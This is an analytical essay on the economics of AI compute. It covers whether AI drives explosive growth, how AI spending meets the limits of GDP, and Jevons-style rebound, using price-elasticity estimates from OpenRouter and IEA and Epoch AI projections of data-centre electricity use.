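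Restrepo concludes that AI need not cause explosive growth, because that would require explosive growth in compute. But the model takes the growth of compute as given, so it leaves out the loop in which output pays for more chips. If the economy spent a constant share of output on chips, compute would grow at least as fast as output. The equation would then require output to grow 1.3 times as fast as itself, which is impossible at any steady rate, so growth would accelerate. The two models therefore differ mainly on whether chip production can keep up with the money available.

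Physical work could also change Restrepo's result. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, assumes that tasks such as handling objects take far more computation than office work. In an example where compute grows about 22% a year, AI takes over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. In between, if physical work accounts for half of output and people do not become more productive at it, output grows half as fast as compute. The computing requirements are rough guesses, but the example shows that compute can outgrow output for decades even if AI could eventually do everything.

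### Whether automation can outrun the slow tasks

Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important, but argue that growth can still become explosive if AI learns new tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli's model has a similar result for AI research.

An equation from Jones and Tonetti shows how fast this would have to be. When capital's share of income is stable, income per person grows at roughly

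0.5% + x / (1 − σ)

where x is the yearly rate at which people's share of tasks shrinks. People then concentrate on fewer tasks and do more of each. With σ at 0.3:

| Time for people's share of tasks to halve | Yearly growth in income per person |
|---|---|
| 41 years (US business since 1950) | 3% |
| 17 years (start of the computer-industry case) | 6% |
| 8 years | 14% |
| 4 years | 29% |
| 1 year | 170% |

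Actual US growth has been closer to 2%, because other influences on productivity were slightly negative. Bayesian Investor, who thinks automation will happen much earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Even with strong bottlenecks, growth could reach that rate if people's share of tasks halves about every four years, ten times as fast as in the past.

By Tadepalli's figures, the human share of work in AI research could halve about every 100 days. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether progress on software and research tasks will carry over to nursing, construction and other work that AI can't do at a computer. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise attributes most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to their different views on bottlenecks.

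Automating physical work quickly would take robots and factories as well as chips. The faster AI gets past the slow tasks in the wider economy, the less likely energy and material use are to stay flat.

### When spending on AI reaches the limits of GDP

Davidson and colleagues model spending on chips as growing in step with output. Recent spending has grown far faster than output because AI has taken a rising share of output. This can't continue indefinitely, since that share would have to stop rising well short of 100%.

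According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute for a frontier training run costs about $500 million, and training compute grows fivefold a year. If computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, the cost of a run rises 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, one run would cost 1% of the current US GDP of about $30 trillion in a little over five years, and all of it in about nine. World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity* similarly concludes that, on the current trend, AI investment would matter for the whole economy within five years and become unaffordable within a decade.

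Investors may stop investing much earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many businesses struggle to adopt AI and that returns on investments of hundreds of billions of dollars are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and economic growth as possible limits on compute.

Once AI's share of GDP stops rising, spending on chips can grow only as fast as the economy. With computing power per dollar still growing 1.5-fold a year, compute would grow as follows:

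| Economic growth | Growth of compute |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1.53-fold |
| 10% a year | 1.65-fold |
| 30% a year | 1.95-fold |

Even an economy growing 30% a year could not sustain 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute. Output would have to triple every year, or chips would have to improve much faster than they do now. Automated hardware research might speed up chip improvement enough, which is another reason it matters so much in the model of Davidson and colleagues.

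As in the earlier example of a slowdown, capability could then outgrow compute more easily. If compute grew 1.53-fold a year while algorithmic efficiency still tripled, capability would outgrow compute at any elasticity above 0.28, and all the estimates for the time horizon are higher than that. But a limit on spending would also restrict experiments, and if efficiency growth slowed in proportion to compute growth, the elasticity would still have to exceed 0.58.

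## Why total computing and electricity use can rise as efficiency improves

When each AI task needs less compute, total use can still rise, because people run more tasks. Economists call this extra use rebound. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had raised coal consumption by making coal worth using for new purposes. Rebound that exceeds the original saving is now called the "Jevons paradox".

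### The break-even point

Let η be efficiency, the amount of AI work that one unit of compute performs. Suppose that sellers pass every gain on to buyers, so that the price p equals 1/η. If demand has a constant price elasticity e, a 1% fall in price raises the amount of work people buy by about e%:

work = B · p^(−e)

Here B is the level of demand at a given price. Dividing the work by η gives the compute it takes:

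total use = B · η^(e−1)

When efficiency improves, total use falls if the elasticity of demand, e, is below one and rises if it is above one. If e is 0.5, a tenfold gain in efficiency leads people to buy 3.2 times as much work, and total use falls to 32% of its old level. If e is 1.5, they buy 32 times as much, and total use rises 3.2-fold.

Demand for AI work can also rise at any given price when models become able to write software or work as agents.

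| Price elasticity e | Total use after a tenfold efficiency gain | Total use if B also triples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 times | 0.95 times |
| 0.7 | 0.50 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | unchanged | 3 times |
| 1.5 | 3.2 times | 9.5 times |

Total use can therefore rise without a Jevons paradox. In log points, it rises whenever B grows faster than (1 − e) times the growth of efficiency. If e is 0.7 and efficiency triples each year, B needs to grow only 1.4-fold a year for total use to rise.

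The rebound also depends on how much of the efficiency gain is passed on in lower prices. Suppose electricity makes up 10% of the cost of AI work and chips become ten times as energy-efficient, with no change in their price or speed. The cost of the work falls by only 9%. Even with a price elasticity of 1.5, people buy just 15% more of it, and electricity use falls by 88%. An algorithm that needs a tenth of the computing saves chips as well as electricity, so it causes much more rebound. Rebound is also weaker if sellers keep part of the saving as profit.

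### The DeepSeek episode

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on the cheaply trained V3. Many commentators predicted that AI companies would buy fewer advanced chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied by citing the Jevons paradox.

In an essay written soon afterwards, Epoch AI agreed that spending on compute would rise but thought the analogy with energy was a poor reason to expect it. Most studies of modern energy markets find that rebound cancels only part of the saving, and the size of the rebound varies between markets. More efficient use of water has often increased total consumption, while better fuel economy in cars mostly saves money.

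The essay bases its case on two effects. Better algorithms increase the return on large training runs, because the same compute produces a better model. Cheaper AI also replaces other inputs, above all human labour, so buyers shift spending to it. The second effect requires the elasticity of substitution between AI and other inputs (σ) to be above one.

Narayanan and Pace show how σ determines the price elasticity in a market where AI competes with human work:

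e = σ − (σ − 1) × AI's share of spending

If σ is 2, e is 1.9 when AI has 10% of the market and 1.1 when it has 90%. As AI's share approaches 100%, e approaches one, and further efficiency gains stop raising total use unless the market itself grows. If σ is below one, e is below one too.

Epoch AI's argument also assumes that better algorithms work in the largest training runs, that larger runs will keep opening up valuable new uses, and that investors will pay for the larger runs. Epoch AI judged that DeepSeek's main innovations met the first condition. It argues that if AI could do all human work, spending on compute might approach labour's share of US GDP, about 60%. When the essay was written, spending on all computing hardware was about 0.6% of GDP.

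Spending has since risen sharply. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, double its share before the AI boom. Capital spending by five large technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to grow by another 75% in 2026. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

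These figures contradict the prediction that cheaper methods would soon reduce spending. They are weaker evidence that cheaper methods caused the increase, since companies that expected AI to become very valuable might have spent as much without DeepSeek's savings. Much of the money also pays for capacity that companies hope to use later. Epoch AI's essay itself gives a precedent for a reversal, since spending on computers rose to about 1% of US GDP by 2000 and then fell as a share of the economy, although computing kept getting cheaper.

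### Estimates of the price elasticity

The best data on how buyers respond to AI prices come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between hundreds of models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared companies that sell access to the same open-weight model at different prices, so differences in model quality could not distort the comparison. They estimated a price elasticity of demand of 1.11 (standard error 0.22). A cruder estimate that ignored differences between models was only 0.55.

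An elasticity of 1.11 is just above the break-even point of 1, but it includes the effect of customers moving from one seller to another. If every seller cut its price at once, customers would gain nothing by switching, and sales would rise less. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that a Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run. They don't rule out a larger response over several years, since firms need time to decide where to use AI. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically, so part of the measured response may not reflect customers' choices.

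Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*) compared different models on the same marketplace and found an elasticity of about 0.7. This could be too low, because expensive models may have advantages that the data do not capture. When they looked at the effect of changes in a model's own price, they estimated 0.87, with a 95% interval of 0.36 to 1.49. Developers' profit margins suggest a higher figure, between 1.4 and 1.9, if developers set prices to maximise profit.

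These figures all describe demand for one model or one seller. Both studies remove market-wide changes from the data to compare products at the same moment, so they cannot measure how the whole market responds when all prices fall. That market-wide elasticity is the e in the formula for total use.

OpenRouter's growth suggests that B has risen a great deal. The marketplace handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion by October 2026, which is growth of about 35 times a year. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a token from a model of given quality fell 71% a year over the same period. With an elasticity of 0.7, the fall in price would explain only about a quarter of the growth in tokens, measured in logarithms, and with 1.11 it would explain a little under two-fifths. The rest must come from new users, new kinds of work and customers who moved to OpenRouter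 from elsewhere. Customers who moved add nothing to total use, and they may account for some of the growth, since OpenRouter's revenue has grown faster than that of OpenAI or Anthropic.

Buyers have also taken most of the gain as better models. The average price they paid per token fell only 17% a year, while the price for a given quality fell much faster. Individual releases seldom cause a visible jump in demand. Demirer and colleagues found an unusual rise in total token use after only one major release in 2025, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. New uses seem to build up gradually over many releases.

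### Two models of AI and energy

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI sector to the Global Change Analysis Model, which simulates energy, the economy and the climate. In its baseline US scenario, electricity per operation stays fixed, a 1% rise in income raises demand for computation by 2.5%, and a 1% fall in the price of computing raises it by 0.7%. AI data centres in this scenario use about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 830 in 2050, roughly a tenth of US electricity.

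Changing the price elasticity to 0.2 or 1.2 changes electricity use by no more than 5%, while raising the income elasticity to 3.5 increases it by about 150% by mid-century. Kim and colleagues conclude that income growth matters far more than price. But such different price elasticities can give nearly the same result only if the baseline price of computing stays within about 10% of its starting level. We can therefore learn little from the model about what happens when prices fall as steeply as they have on OpenRouter. The model also measures AI services in operations, so it leaves out better algorithms.

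Its demand growth also looks far too slow. The baseline fixes electricity per operation, so computation only doubles between 2030 and 2050, as electricity use does. In a scenario with rapid efficiency gains, chips and data centres double their performance every 2.34 years until 2035, and AI electricity use falls so low that Kim and colleagues call the result implausible. But that is a 1.34-fold gain a year, slightly below the recent gain in operations per joule, so the implausible result probably comes from the slow growth of demand rather than from the efficiency assumption.

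Asai and Takayanagi (2026), in *AI Development, Energy Markets, and Macroeconomy*, make nearly opposite assumptions. In their model of the Japanese economy, the supply of energy is fixed, the AI sector combines energy with capital, and AI can easily replace labour, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.05 taken from a study of industrial robots. When the AI sector's productivity rises 100-fold, GDP grows to 2.5 times its original level and the price of energy rises almost sevenfold. Household welfare rises only 1.8-fold because the economy has to invest more of its output. Labour's share of income drops from 55% to 31%.

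The jump in energy prices results from assuming a high elasticity of substitution and a fixed energy supply. While AI is a small part of the economy (0.2% of GDP at the start), the price elasticity of demand for it, e, is close to the elasticity of substitution. If e stayed at 2.05 and energy prices did not change, a 100-fold efficiency gain would raise AI's energy use about 126-fold. The fixed supply makes this impossible, so the price rises until other users give up enough energy. Under the model's assumptions about households, a price seven times as high cuts their energy use by about two-thirds relative to the other goods they buy.

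Asai and Takayanagi describe the result as a Jevons paradox, but total energy use in their model cannot rise. Over several years, such high prices would lead companies to build more power stations, so the sevenfold price rise is best understood as what could happen if supply failed to respond. The exact figure also depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution. Raising it from 2.05 to 2.15 doubles the response of energy prices. The formula for total use shows why such small changes matter, since adding 0.1 to e multiplies the effect of a 100-fold efficiency gain by 1.6.

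AI could also change energy use outside data centres. The IEA estimates that extra economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. The increase would be small because most of the growth would be in services and in rich countries, where energy use rises less with output. Using AI to run factories, buildings and power grids more efficiently could save about 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if companies overcome the obstacles to adopting it.

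### Current totals and projections

In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Drawing 10 gigawatts all year would use about 88 terawatt-hours. By July, Epoch AI estimated that AI compute was drawing tens of gigawatts.

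Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. Growth in new supply has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since. If new supply keeps growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will also slow towards 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

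Electricity use is growing much more slowly than compute. All data centres together used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before, while use by AI-focused data centres rose 50%. The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. Its *Energy demand from AI*, published in 2025, projected almost the same amount for 2030, 945 terawatt-hours. The agency now considers very rapid growth before 2030 less likely because of equipment shortages, but high demand after 2030 more likely.

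The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is about 25% a year, half the growth rate in 2025. If operations per joule keep rising 1.4-fold a year, computation in these data centres could grow only about 1.75-fold a year, much more slowly than chip supply is growing now. The projection may therefore be too low unless growth in chip sales slows or efficiency improves faster.

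Efficiency gains may have been faster in 2025. The world's stock of AI compute tripled that year, according to Epoch AI's estimate, while electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by half. These figures imply that compute per unit of electricity doubled. If it doubled every year, compute could grow about 2.5-fold a year without exceeding the IEA's projection for electricity use. But the comparison probably exaggerates the gain, because Epoch AI counts the chips available at the end of the year, many of which had run for only a few months. The compute and electricity figures also do not cover exactly the same facilities.

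### When total use would flatten

Total use would stop growing if B's growth rate were no more than (1 − e) times that of efficiency. Data centres came close to this between 2010 and 2018. Wiesner and colleagues report that data centres' computation rose 550% over that period, while their electricity use rose only about 6%. Efficiency improved roughly sixfold, nearly enough to offset the growth in computing. The researchers attribute the small rise in electricity use to steady efficiency gains and saturated demand, since people can watch only so much video and make only so many searches.

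They doubt that reasoning models have a similar limit, because a model can always use more compute to think for longer or check its work. They think that even if hardware became ten times as efficient and software 1,000 times as efficient, models would reason more deeply and people would use them more widely, so energy use would not fall. But buyers will pay for extra reasoning only while the improvement is worth its cost. Demirer and colleagues found that most tokens on OpenRouter came from models well below the frontier, and that people used much less capable models for translation and trivia than for programming. Demand for simple tasks may therefore level off while demand for agents keeps growing. In that case, total use would flatten only once people ran out of valuable new work to give to AI.

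In *The Generalized Jevons Paradox and the Future of Energy*, Oman, Espagne and Fressoz (2026) find that efficiency and total resource use have risen together worldwide, and that consumption of almost every material has grown over time. They warn against treating this pattern as an economic law, partly because population and output also grew at unprecedented rates in the twentieth century.

A shortage of power or chips could stop growth even while demand is strong. The IEA describes slow grid connections, a backlog of gas turbine orders and a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. It expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. Some US developers plan to generate their own electricity from gas, and data centres worldwide may have 15 to 27 gigawatts of this gas capacity by 2030. If it ran constantly, it would generate 130 to 240 terawatt-hours a year, between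 a quarter and a half of the growth in electricity use that the IEA projects for data centres. In practice it would generate less, because a reliable supply needs 30–70% more capacity than the data centre uses.

Such shortages usually delay growth without ending it, since high prices encourage companies to build more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If so, once new chips and power stations were ready, customers would quickly use them and total use would start rising again.

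Higher electricity prices alone would probably reduce demand for AI work only modestly. If electricity makes up 10% of the cost of AI work, tripling its price raises that cost by 20%, and with a price elasticity of 0.7, people buy about 12% less. If demand kept growing at its recent rate, it would make up for that loss within months. Even the sevenfold price rise in Asai and Takayanagi's model would reduce purchases by about 28%. Electricity prices would matter more if chips became much cheaper, because electricity would then make up a larger share of the cost.

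Governments could also limit total use directly. Wiesner and colleagues propose taxes on the environmental costs of computing or caps on the energy that data centres may use. Total use could still rise under a tax if demand grew quickly enough, whereas a cap would keep electricity use fixed, so any further gain in efficiency would go entirely into more AI work.
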